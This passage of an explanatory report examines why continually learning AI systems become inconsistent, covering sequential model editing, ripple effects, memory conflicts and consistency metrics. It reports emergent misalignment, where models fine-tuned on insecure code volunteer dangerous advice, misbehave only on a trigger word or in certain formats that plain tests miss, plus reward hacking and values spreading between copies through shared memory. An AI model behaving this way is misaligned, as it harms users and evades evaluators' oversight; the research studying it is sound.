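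| Order of lessons | Final weights | Score of a (target 1) | Score of b (target −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, then b | (0.04, −1.28) | 0.04 | −1 |
| b, then a | (1, −0.8) | 1 | −0.04 |

Two copies that learn the same lessons in different orders end up with different dispositions, because each keeps only its latest lesson. The lessons are compatible, since weights of (1, −2) satisfy both targets. Alternating between them would approach those weights, cutting the remaining error by 40% at each turn, but a system that learns from a stream of customers may see a particular request only once. Losing a lesson produces a contradiction if some other part of the system's behaviour still reflects it. The copy that learned a first, for example, might still tell customers that it refuses such requests when it may now either accept or refuse them. To explain a difference between two copies, an evaluator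 needs a log of the updates in order.

Language models show the same effect when researchers edit facts one at a time. Model editing makes a model give a new answer to a particular prompt, usually by changing its weights. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, study methods that treat a layer of the network as a lookup table, in which an input pattern called a key retrieves a stored value. An edit changes the layer's weights so that the key retrieves a different value. This is the same sort of linear problem as the invented example, but with far more dimensions.

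Two well-known editing methods, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, failed after about 2,000 sequential edits to a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. The model lost both the new facts and much of its general language ability. The same kind of method was still effective at 10,000 edits when it computed them all jointly.

Liu and colleagues connect the collapse to growth in the weights. In the worst case, the weights grow in proportion to the number of edits under methods that don't account for earlier edits, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under methods that protect earlier keys. Their own method keeps a running record of how all the keys overlap and uses it to correct each new update. In theory, this produces the same weights after every edit as joint editing would, and the growth has a fixed limit. In the invented example, an equivalent method would reach (1, −2) whichever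 lesson came first.

Order effects can therefore be avoided in principle, at least for separate facts with known answers. The guarantee can fail when edits to an early layer change the inputs to later ones. It also requires each edit to have a definite target, which a customer's rating does not provide.

The number of updates does not reliably predict the damage. *HiEdit* (2026) gives examples with up to 20,000 edits, in which competing methods often produced collapsed output or lost edits, especially early ones. But *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) describes methods with a normalisation step in which early edits help to stabilise later ones, and removing that step made performance collapse at once. On a Llama 3.1 model, the overall score of the method in *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) fell from 67.3% after 20 edits to 59.2% after only 40. Damage can also build up without ordinary tests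 detecting it. *KLOD* (2026) suggests that each edit slightly shifts the probabilities of answers it was not aimed at, and that these shifts may accumulate. All of this evidence comes from deliberate edits to research models without live users.

### Facts that do not spread to their consequences

Removing order effects does not make an edited model consistent. After 10,000 edits with Liu and colleagues' corrected method, Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, gave the new answer to 91.3% of the edited prompts in CounterFact, a standard test set, but to only 49.0% of paraphrases. The paraphrase figure was already 54.4% after the first 1,000 edits, so the long sequence of updates explains little of the gap. On another test set, ZsRE, the model gave the new answer to 84.5% of paraphrases. For many CounterFact items, the model gives the new answer under one wording but not another, like the assistant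 that treats "a refund" and "my money back" differently.

The consequences of an edited fact are less closely related to it than paraphrases are. If a model learns that someone has moved from Paris to Rome, its answer about which country they live in should change too. Researchers call such knock-on changes ripple effects, a term that also covers unwanted changes to unrelated facts. *ChainEdit* (2025) credits Cohen and colleagues with the first systematic test of both, in 2024. That work and a 2023 test by Zhong and colleagues examined consequences that follow from an edit with certainty. Hase and colleagues report that edits generalised poorly to these consequences.

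Hase and colleagues wanted to include consequences that are only probable. Someone who studied architecture probably became an architect, so the right answer after an edit is a probability. Because nobody knows what that probability should be in the real world, the researchers built a small artificial world in which they could calculate it.

Hase and colleagues took entities such as people and places from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and generated simple sentences about them, each with a subject, a relation and an object. They used ten relations in five linked pairs. For instance, place of education affects occupation, and place of birth affects citizenship. They made some sentences false on purpose, so that the data gave evidence for each fact without making it certain. Other sentences used "and", "or" and "not", or labelled a claim true or false. The corpus covered 100,000 true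 facts in 204 million tokens. They trained a language model with 83 million weights on it from scratch, and the model memorised more than 90% of the facts.

The yardstick was a Bayesian model fitted to the same corpus. For a basic fact, such as where a person studied, it counts how often each answer appears, adds one to every count and divides by the total. For a dependent fact, such as occupation, it averages over the possible upstream facts:

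p(occupation) = Σ p(occupation | school) × p(school)

An edit is treated as extra observations of the new fact. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an edit changes which university a woman attended, and that 60% of the new university's graduates in the corpus are politicians, compared with 2% of the old one's. If the edit raises the probability that she attended the new university to 95% and leaves 5% on the old one, the probability that she is a politician should be 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.571.

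Hase and colleagues ran 5,000 test cases, and in each one they edited the language model by fine-tuning it (training it a little further) on a new fact. In one case they changed where Grace Stone Coates had studied. The Bayesian model then changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The language model learned the new university but did not update her occupation. It did not even come to accept a sentence stating that it "is true" that she studied there.

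The results below cover the cases where the edit should have changed the answer to a dependent fact. Each figure is the share of the language model's answers that agreed with the Bayesian model.

| Fact tested | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90% | 100% |
| The dependent fact about the same subject | 97% | 1% |
| The same relation for another subject | 91% | 90% |
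| The dependent relation for another subject | 98% | 98% |

This edit was a success by the usual measures, because the model adopted the new fact and other subjects were almost unaffected. But the model was wrong about 99% of the new fact's consequences. Its probabilities for them were off by 0.59 on average, up from 0.34 before the edit.

On the logical tests, the average violation across all edits rose from 0.40 to 0.52 for statements labelled true or false, but stayed at 0.34 for "and" and 0.21 for "or". The model broke these rules before it was edited, so an evaluator who measured only the edited version would blame the update for faults that were already there. The experiment used one editing method and a very small model, and Hase and colleagues accept that a larger model might do better.

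The overlap rule suggests why edits can fail to change related answers. Training on a sentence about a person's education changes the model's answer about their occupation only to the extent that the two share weights in the right way, and ordinary training does nothing to make that sharing match how strongly education is evidence about occupation. *ChainEdit* describes work by Qin and colleagues (2024) that analyses helpful ripple effects using the similarity between the gradients of an edited fact and those of related facts, which is the large-network counterpart of overlap.

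*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) presents new facts inside stories and trains the model on questions that take several steps to answer. The stories helped in every setting tested, and when the model was trained on five batches in sequence, it forgot only a little of what it had learned from earlier ones. A bare fact seems to provide too little information for training. A customer's low rating provides even less, because it doesn't show which rule was wrong or what else should change.

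### Lessons that spread too far

Some lessons generalize too broadly. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas. Jan Betley and others first described this in 2025, in *Emergent Misalignment*. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) give a fuller account in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*.

Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to a set of harmless questions unrelated to code, whereas the original model gave none. When a user mentioned being bored, for example, it suggested looking for expired medicines to take. The rate was about 50% for the more capable GPT-4.1, and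 weaker models hardly showed the effect.

Fine-tuning on secure code did not cause this, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user in the example had asked for it, for a security class, for example. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model learns the apparent intent behind the answers more than the code itself.

The change is also uneven, so it involves incoherence as well as drift. The fine-tuned models usually still refuse explicit requests for harmful help. No single rule about avoiding harm would allow a model to refuse such a request and then volunteer dangerous advice to a bored user. The models' behaviour also depends on format. Asking for answers inside a Python template raised the rate of misaligned answers in every model trained on insecure code, including some that had looked unaffected. In another experiment, the model misbehaved only when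 the user's message contained a trigger word. An evaluator who asks only plain questions could pass a version that fails badly in a different format.

Frequent testing may not catch the problem early. Betley and colleagues tested checkpoints of a Qwen coding model every ten training steps. The model's growing tendency to write insecure code was visible before step 40, but their alignment tests could not distinguish the model from one trained on secure code until after about that step. In a system that receives many small updates, the first few could therefore appear to have taught only what was intended.

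*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about why such narrow data has such broad effects. One explanation is that a language model can already imitate many characters, and training on bad answers brings out a bad one. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified a feature in GPT-4o's internal activations that responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. The same feature was the most effective one for steering the original model towards misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), removing a small set of persona-related directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to a model with no fine-tuning produced misalignment rates of up to 45.4%.

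Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that explanations based on an evil persona overlook how much depends on the data. Before fine-tuning a model, they measured how far its activations for each of 822 test prompts were from the centre of its activations for the training examples. After fine-tuning, the model tended to give less harmful answers to the more distant prompts. The average rank correlation over 12 combinations of model and training data was −0.73, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance increased. Models that were only instructed to be evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind. Changing the format of the training data while keeping its content reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average.

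Li and colleagues also found that the internal direction associated with misalignment varied with the training data. When they identified the direction in a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice, the second model's misalignment rose from 4.48% to 15.28%.

An intervention is better evidence of a cause than a correlation is, and Li and colleagues relied on an AI judge whose scores correlated with human ratings at only about 0.6. But the two explanations can be partly compatible, since a stored character might be the source of the bad behaviour while similarity to the training data determines where it appears. An evaluator can include test items at several distances from the recent training data without choosing between the explanations.

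Wording matters a great deal even when the meaning barely changes. Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of eight questions, which left their meaning largely unchanged. In four models, the average harmfulness scores for the same question then varied by 51 to 74 points on a 100-point scale. A small fixed set of test items could easily miss variation that large.

Apparent recovery from misalignment can also be misleading. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to correct misaligned models almost immediately, but much of that effect came from differences in the length of the training answers. When the lengths were matched, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. If the same happened in a system that keeps learning, finding no misalignment after one update would be little evidence that the system would be aligned after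 the next.

These experiments all used deliberate fine-tuning in a laboratory, mostly on bad data. The best evidence of a comparable spread in a released product is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company's own investigation of a mostly harmless habit.

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI traced it to the reward for sounding nerdy, which was used to train a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. This personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward tended to be higher for answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than for other answers to the same problem.

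OpenAI applied that reward only to responses with the Nerdy instructions. But during training, goblin and gremlin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without them. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which the reward favoured some answers that mentioned the creatures, the model produced more such answers, and developers then used some of the model's outputs as examples for later training. OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026 and removed the reward. However, it had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, and that model also mentioned the creatures.

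Pacchiardi and colleagues classify both the goblins and emergent misalignment as "propensity cross-contamination", in which changing one tendency affects another that seems unrelated. The goblins spread over several releases through training that OpenAI's staff set up, so they are not an example of a system learning by itself from its users. But a system that trains on its own conversations would have a similar loop built in. If an assistant of this kind picked up a habit of reading the refund policy leniently, and the habit spread to some kinds of request more than others, the assistant would contradict itself.

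### Memories that disagree with the weights

OpenAI dealt with GPT-5.5's tendency to mention goblins partly by adding an instruction against it to Codex, its coding tool. The tendency stayed in the weights, and OpenAI published a command that removes the instruction for anyone who wants the goblins back. In such a system, the text the model reads conflicts with a tendency in its weights.

A stored memory can create the same conflict. Pinter and Elhadad argued in 2023 that developers should update external documents instead of editing models. Hase and colleagues point out that even these critics of model editing recognise that the documents may conflict with what the model learned in training.

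The invented assistant has a 45-day note that conflicts with the 30-day rule in its weights. Suppose the note comes from a sales promotion, and the search step finds it for 90% of requests that mention "a refund" but only 20% of those that mention "my money back". The kettle's owner then has a 90% or a 20% chance of getting the money, depending on the wording. The assistant would answer consistently if it used only the weights or only the note. The contradiction comes entirely from the search, so an evaluator should record which memories the system retrieved for each answer before looking for a conflict inside the network.

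Memories and weights can also come to conflict because they change at different times. When the promotion ends, the shop deletes the note. But if the developer has already trained the weights on conversations from the promotion, the 45-day rule may remain in them.

If many copies of a model share one memory, a bad note can affect them all. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* warns that goals and values could spread between copies through shared memory. As an early example of such sharing, it describes several copies of Anthropic's coding agent reading the same instruction file while working on one task. The paper is arguing about future systems and does not test the warning experimentally. ChatGPT's reported mistakes about its users show that false memories get into released products, but they don't show how often those memories conflict with the model's weights, or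 which of the two determines the model's behavior when they do.

### Users who want different things

Before release, developers can choose their training examples and leave out those likely to teach the wrong lesson. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that developers lose much of this control when a system keeps learning after deployment, because by default nobody selects the data with the system's values in mind. The data will also include feedback from people who disagree.

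If each user has a separate copy, every copy may be consistent even though the users disagree. If all the feedback goes into one set of weights, those weights have to fit everyone's feedback. Suppose the shop's staff test the invented assistant with formal messages and reward correct refusals, while its customers write casually and reward refunds. For the same late purchase, staff feedback trains the assistant toward a score of 2 on (1, 1), and customer feedback trains it toward −1 on (1, −1). The only weights that satisfy both groups are (0.5, 1.5), the same pair that a single complaint produced earlier.

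Learning all the feedback jointly solves the problem of order but produces this contradiction, even though the assistant would fit the training data perfectly. If staff and customers wrote in the same style, the assistant could not tell them apart. With equal amounts of feedback from each group, the weights that minimise the squared error would give their shared request a score of 0.5, the average of the two targets, and everyone would get the same narrow refusal. The contradiction requires a disagreement between users that correlates with something the system can detect, such as tone, language or time of day.

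This arithmetic doesn't show how often the problem occurs in practice. Cursor's loop trained one model on its users' pooled reactions, so the conditions for the problem have existed in a commercial product, although the failures the company described were reward hacking. An evaluator with access to the feedback can look for the problem directly by first finding groups of users who reward opposite answers to equivalent requests. The evaluator can then list what distinguishes the groups' messages and vary those features one at a time in the test items.

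## Measuring scatter and contradiction in a single version

An evaluator can measure a version only if it stays the same throughout the test. If the refund assistant learns from every conversation, someone who sends it the same request 30 times may be testing 30 slightly different systems. To prevent this, the evaluator copies the weights and stored memory, turns off updating in the copy, and restores the original memory before each session. Any remaining variation then comes from the version itself.

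### Building the test set

Repeating an item reveals only scatter, so most of the test set must be linked items, whose answers constrain one another. The examples below use the invented refund assistant and its 30-day policy.

| Link between the items | Example | What a consistent version does |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | A late request for "a refund" and the same request for "my money back" | Grants both equally often |
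| Negation | The probability that a customer will return a kettle within 30 days, and the probability that the customer will not | Gives two figures that add up to 1 |
| Logical link | The probability that a kettle comes back, that it is intact if it comes back, and that it comes back intact | Gives a third figure equal to the product of the first two |
| Like cases | The same late request in a polite message and in an angry one | Grants both equally often |
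| Stated rule and actual choice | "What is your return period?" and a request made on day 40 | Decides as its stated rule requires |

Writing such items by hand is slow, and a badly written item can make a sound system look faulty. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues automated the work for models that predict events in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). They took questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and had a language model write more from news articles. A model then combined these questions into linked sets. Random combinations tend to be absurd, such as a question about the value of SpaceX given Sri Lanka's rice harvest, so the researchers had a model rate 2,000 combinations for relevance and kept the best 200 for each check.

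A further call to a language model rejected sets whose questions did not have the intended logical relation, which is an easy mistake to make. For example, "the customer will keep the kettle" is not the negation of "the customer will return the kettle within 30 days", because both are false if the customer returns it on day 35. An assistant could consistently give these claims probabilities of 40% and 50%, but a test that required them to add up to 100% would wrongly lower its score.

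Paleka and colleagues also asked for each forecast separately. If the evaluator asks both questions in one session, the system can read its first answer and make the second consistent with it. The test then measures how well the system keeps to what it has just written, which is weak evidence that two customers asking in separate chats would get consistent answers.

The evaluator then repeats every item, and the number of repeats limits what the test can detect. If the assistant refuses in 24 of 30 sessions, its true refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 66% to 94%. A reply that has a 1% chance of appearing in each session would be absent from about 74% of 30-session tests (0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74). It takes about 300 repeats to have a 95% chance of seeing that reply at least once. The sampling settings should match those of the released product, because testing at a lower temperature,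 which makes a model's replies less random, reduces scatter in the test but not for customers.

### Scatter as a share of error

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, wanted to know whether AI systems mostly fail in the same way each time or in a different way each time. They did the work in a fellowship programme run by the AI company Anthropic. Their measure splits a model's average error on a question into two parts. Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is the spread of its individual answers around that average:

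error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

A value of 0 means all the error is systematic, and a value of 1 means all of it comes from variation between attempts.

The kettle item shows how this works with squared error. Give a correct refusal a score of 1 and a mistaken refund a score of 0, and let p be the probability of a correct refusal. The target is 1, so the squared error is 0 for a correct reply and 1 for a wrong one, and it averages 1 − p. The average answer is p, which makes bias² equal to (1 − p)². The variance is p(1 − p). Dividing the variance by the error gives

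p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p

For a single item with a right and a wrong answer, error-incoherence is simply the accuracy.

| Accuracy | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence | Chance that two replies disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 32% |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.99 | 2% |

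An assistant that improves from 50% to 90% accuracy becomes far more predictable for customers, but its error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.9. This measure is therefore likely to rise when a system is learning successfully.

The measure is more informative over many items, because the researchers divide the total variance by the total error. Suppose one assistant is right 90% of the time on each of 100 items, while another is always right on 90 items and always wrong on the other 10. Both are 90% accurate, but the first scores 0.9 and the second scores 0. Taking a majority vote over several attempts would remove most of the first assistant's mistakes but none of the second's.

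Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion weights, all from 2025. The tasks included graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench) and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. The software results follow the arithmetic above exactly because each automatic test either passes or fails. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers mainly used a logarithmic version of the split, and they let the commercial models state a probability for each option, so error-incoherence on these questions need not equal accuracy.

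They collected at least 30 samples per question. For GPQA and MMLU, they placed ten different sets of worked examples before the question and took three samples with each set. The variance on these two benchmarks therefore includes the effect of irrelevant prompt changes as well as pure scatter. With more samples per prompt, an evaluator could separate the two by calculating the variance within each prompt and the variance between the prompts' averages.

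The clearest result is that variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Longer reasoning usually means a harder question, so the researchers also split the attempts at each question at the median length. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones but had much higher error-incoherence. Allowing more reasoning through the models' settings, however, slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

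The results for model size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions. On the hardest group, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though the researchers call this trend noisy. In a separate experiment, they trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million weights, to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curve. As these networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance.

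The underlying idea comes from a survey that Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, published in 2023. Four people listed 60 entities, including AI models, animals, well-known people and institutions. Five others ranked them by intelligence, and six more ranked them by coherence, which the survey described partly as pursuing one fixed goal and partly as not undermining oneself. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. Only 11 people did the ranking, so the survey can suggest a hypothesis but hardly test it.

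### The dispute over the "hot mess"

In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a post on the AI-risk forum LessWrong, RobertM objects that the paper switches between the technical and ordinary definitions of incoherence. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would have a very high error-incoherence but hardly ever make mistakes, and a broken model that always gave the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. RobertM also argues that the paper's abstract presents the results on model size one-sidedly. For Google's Gemma 3 models on one benchmark, error-incoherence fell with model size on four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest.

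One commenter objected that the best strategy in many games is to randomise, so a perfect player would have a large variance. Another thought it obvious that harder tasks produce more random mistakes, since nothing about a hard task makes a model more likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

In a reply, the paper's team agreed with some of this and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. They distinguished it from two other properties that people call coherence: making few errors, and making the same kind of error throughout one transcript. Hägele and colleagues then changed the term in the paper to "error-incoherence" and revised their online summary. They now describe the relationship between error-incoherence and model intelligence as inconsistent, and its relationship with reasoning length as their most robust finding.

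Sohl-Dickstein accepted that parts of the original summary were sloppy but defended the paper. He pointed out that two of its three settings show a clear positive relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence. Those two are the opinion survey and the small imitation networks, however, and the evidence from the third, actual language models, is mixed. He also argued that low bias with high variance is much better than the reverse, because any unwanted goal would differ from one attempt to the next. He added that developers work hard to reduce total error but put no real pressure on how it divides into bias and variance.

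The result on reasoning length may also have a weakness. For some questions, a short argument may make only one answer look plausible, while a long one can make several look plausible. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the question, regardless of the model. To separate this explanation from their own, the researchers would need to vary the length of reasoning at random. The closest they came was adjusting the reasoning settings, which mostly lowered error-incoherence.

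RobertM's objection to the name is convincing. The ratio helps in deciding how to fix errors, but it can rise while both bias and variance fall. An evaluator should therefore report bias² and variance separately, along with the chance that two replies disagree. This chance can be measured without knowing the right answer, and a shop owner can easily understand it.

Error-incoherence also requires a known target, so it cannot score open-ended replies. For those, Hägele and colleagues converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how widely the lists were spread. This captures variation, but the lists for two differently worded refusals may be further apart than those for a refusal and a similarly worded approval.

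### Probabilities that guarantee a loss

A version that assigns a probability of 0.5 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. If each probability is the price of a ticket that pays £1 when the statement is true, the two tickets cost £1.10 together. Exactly one of them pays out, so the buyer loses £0.10.

That simple measure treats all gaps of the same size alike. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.1, but 0.01 is so close to zero that a small shift changes the odds greatly. Paleka and colleagues therefore used a logarithmic score. They imagine a market that opens at the model's probabilities. A trader who moves the price of a claim from q to r gains log r − log q if the claim turns out true and log(1 − r) − log(1 − q) if it turns out false. The score is the largest profit a trader can guarantee by moving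 the prices to consistent values.

With opening prices of 0.5 and 0.6, the trader does best by moving them to about 0.45 and 0.55. If the claim is true, the trader loses about 0.106 on the first price and gains about 0.117 on the second. If it is false, the gain is about 0.096 on the first and the loss about 0.086 on the second. The guaranteed profit is 0.01 either way. For a claim and its negation, the general formula is

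score = −2 log( √(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b) )

where a is the probability of the claim, b is the probability of its negation, and the logarithm is natural. The formula gives 0.01 for 0.5 and 0.6, and about 0.057 for 0.89 and 0.01, which is more than five times as bad. The £0.10 loss and the score of 0.01 describe the same fault on different scales, so an evaluator should never put the two kinds of figure in one column. Paleka and colleagues counted any score of 0.01 or more as a failure.

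They applied ten checks to forecasters built on models from 2024. The failure rates below are for OpenAI's o1-mini on questions from the forecasting sites. The last column gives the correlation, across forecasters, between their scores on a check and their Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome.

| Check | Requirement | o1-mini failures | Correlation with Brier score |
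|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | p(A) + p(not A) = 1 | 58% | 0.60 |
| Paraphrase | p(A) = p(B) if A and B are equivalent | 56% | 0.57 |
| Consequence | p(A) ≤ p(B) if A implies B | 27% | 0.51 |
| And-or | p(A) + p(B) = p(A or B) + p(A and B) | 65% | 0.20 |
| And | p(A and B) is at most the smaller of p(A) and p(B), and at least p(A) + p(B) − 1 | 24% | 0.68 |
| Or | p(A or B) is at least the larger of p(A) and p(B), and at most p(A) + p(B) | 48% | 0.14 |
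| But | p(A or B) = p(A) + p(B and not A) | 60% | 0.20 |
| Conditional | p(A) × p(B given A) = p(A and B) | 41% | 0.92 |
| Double conditional | p(A) × p(B given A) × p(C given A and B) = p(A and B and C) | 30% | 0.78 |
| Expected evidence | p(A) = p(A given B) × p(B) + p(A given not B) × p(not B) | 47% | 0.20 |

A positive correlation means that the forecasters with more contradictions also tended to make worse forecasts. For all ten checks together, the correlation was 0.62 on these questions and 0.49 on the questions from news articles. Consistency can therefore give some indication of accuracy before the outcomes are known. But models that are better in general tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. The forecasters' error rates on MMLU, the general knowledge test, had only slightly lower correlations with the same Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38. Paleka and colleagues tested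 few forecasters and warn that the pattern may not hold for later models.

A system can also pass many of these checks with uninformative answers. As the researchers point out, a forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the paraphrase, negation and expected-evidence checks. By the requirements in the table, it also passes four others and fails only "but", "conditional" and "double conditional", where, for example, 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5. On the questions from news articles, those three checks had the highest correlations with accuracy. A test set should include many checks that an uninformative answer fails.

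Repairing one kind of contradiction may not reduce the others. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asked a model linked questions and adjusted the first answer as the imaginary trader would. This shrank contradictions between a claim and its negation, but did not reliably improve the forecaster's results on other checks or its predictions of events. If a developer trains a system on a published set of checks, a good score on those checks is weak evidence that the system's other probabilities are consistent.

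Scatter can also look like contradiction. Suppose the invented assistant's probabilities for a claim and for its negation both average 0.5, which is consistent, but individual answers vary with a standard deviation of 0.1. The sum of two single answers then has a standard deviation of about 0.14 and differs from 1 by at least 0.1 almost half the time. Paleka and colleagues recognize that forecasts vary between runs and offer a second score that allows for noise. But they set that allowance by hand and left estimating each forecaster's own variation to later work, so some of o1-mini's failures may be scatter. Averaging repeated answers to each item before comparing items removes most of this problem.

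### Preferences that go in circles

To test preferences, the evaluator asks the assistant to choose between every pair of options and counts the cyclic triads, which are sets of three options that it ranks in a circle. Suppose the assistant has five ways to settle a complaint, and it reliably makes these choices:

- It prefers a refund to all the others.
- It prefers a repair to a replacement and to a discount.
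- It prefers a replacement to a voucher and to a discount.
- It prefers a discount to a voucher.
- It prefers a voucher to a repair.

A quick way to count the cycles is to use the number of comparisons each option wins. Five options form ten sets of three, and each set without a cycle has exactly one option that beats the other two. An option that wins w comparisons beats both others in w(w − 1)/2 sets. The refund wins four comparisons, the repair and the replacement win two each, and the discount and the voucher win one each, so 6 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 8 sets have no cycle. In one of the two remaining sets, repair beats replacement, replacement beats voucher, and voucher beats repair. In the other, repair beats discount, discount beats voucher, and voucher beats repair.

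The statistician Maurice Kendall's coefficient of consistence turns this count into a score between 0 and 1. For an odd number of options n with d cyclic triads, it is

1 − 24d / (n³ − n)

which here gives 1 − 48/120 = 0.6. (For an even number of options, 4n replaces n in the denominator.) A score of 0.6 sounds respectable, but it is close to what chance would produce. If the assistant tossed a coin for every comparison, a quarter of all triads would be cyclic, or 2.5 out of ten on average, for a mean score of 0.5. Five options are too few to support a strong claim, and the evaluator should always state what random choices would have scored.

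Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, ran a much larger test. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and asked 18 open-source and 5 proprietary language models which of two events they would prefer. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question several times, with the events in both orders, and recorded how often a model chose each one.

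They then fitted a model in which each event x has an average value μ(x) and a spread σ(x), and the probability of preferring x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

where Φ converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability. If a refund had an average value of 1, a repair had 0, and both had a spread of 0.5, the formula would predict that the assistant chooses the refund 92% of the time. When one set of values predicts a language model's choices well, those choices come close to following a single ranking.

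Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models chose more decisively and that a single set of values predicted their choices better. Cycles became rarer with size, falling below 1% of sampled triads in the largest models. The larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its outcomes. The researchers conclude that coherent value systems emerge as language models grow.

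This result is compatible with what Hägele and colleagues found, although the two seem opposed. A model can have a stable ranking of kayaks and asteroids and still give a different wrong answer to a hard physics question every time. Whether larger models are "more coherent" therefore depends on whether someone has measured the stability of their rankings or the variation in their wrong answers.

The cycle rate also mixes scatter with contradiction. Suppose a version has one consistent ranking of three options but follows it in each choice only 90% of the time. If the choices are independent, a cycle appears in 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of triads. To get the rate below 1%, the version must follow its ranking about 99% of the time. That is easy when the options are as different as a kayak and an asteroid. A low rate over varied events therefore does not rule out cycles among close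 alternatives, such as the shop's five remedies.

The question format also affects these results. Because the models had to choose, the test could not directly record that a model had no preference. Asking in both orders and averaging the results cancels a tendency to pick "A", but also hides it. A model that always picks "A" ends up with a 50% preference for each event and looks indifferent, although its choice depends entirely on which event is labeled "A". The evaluator should report the results for each order separately before averaging them.

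Mazeika and colleagues checked for such effects by repeating the test in seven languages and with different spelling, phrasing and option labels. They also placed the questions after long records of software work. The resulting values correlated highly across these variations. The published comparisons cover GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Even with a high correlation over many events, the values can differ greatly for a few.

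The findings on scale need testing by other methods. Mazeika and colleagues note that greater decisiveness alone could reflect arbitrary choices. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) adopts their procedure and cites their result on model size, but because it also uses forced choice, its results would share any distortion that format introduces.

### Like cases and stated rules

For rules such as the refund policy, the natural measure is the share of matched pairs in which the assistant treats the two requests differently. The evaluator writes, say, 200 late refund requests, each in a formal and a casual version, and estimates the probability that the assistant grants each of the 400. A pair fails if its two probabilities differ by more than a preset tolerance, ε.

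With 30 repeats per request, chance alone can produce many failures. If the assistant's true probability of granting is 0.5 for both requests in a pair, the observed rates will differ by more than 0.1 in over a third of pairs. Chance produces far fewer failures when the assistant nearly always refuses or nearly always grants both requests. For uncertain cases, the evaluator can run more repeats or count a failure only when the gap is too large for chance to explain.

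Averaging over all the pairs shows only whether casual writing helps or hurts overall, but it does so much more precisely. Even if every probability is near 0.5, 200 pairs with 30 repeats on each side are enough to estimate the average advantage of writing casually to within about 2 percentage points. The average can still be zero when individual customers get very unequal treatment, for example if casual writing helps with kettles and hurts with shoes. The failure rate would show this, so both figures belong in the results.

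The evaluator can similarly measure the gap between what the assistant says and what it does by asking for its rule in one set of sessions and testing its decisions in another. If the assistant always says the return period is 30 days but grants 20% of requests made on day 40, it breaks its stated rule in 20% of those cases. Like-case pairs would miss this gap if the assistant were equally lax with everyone.

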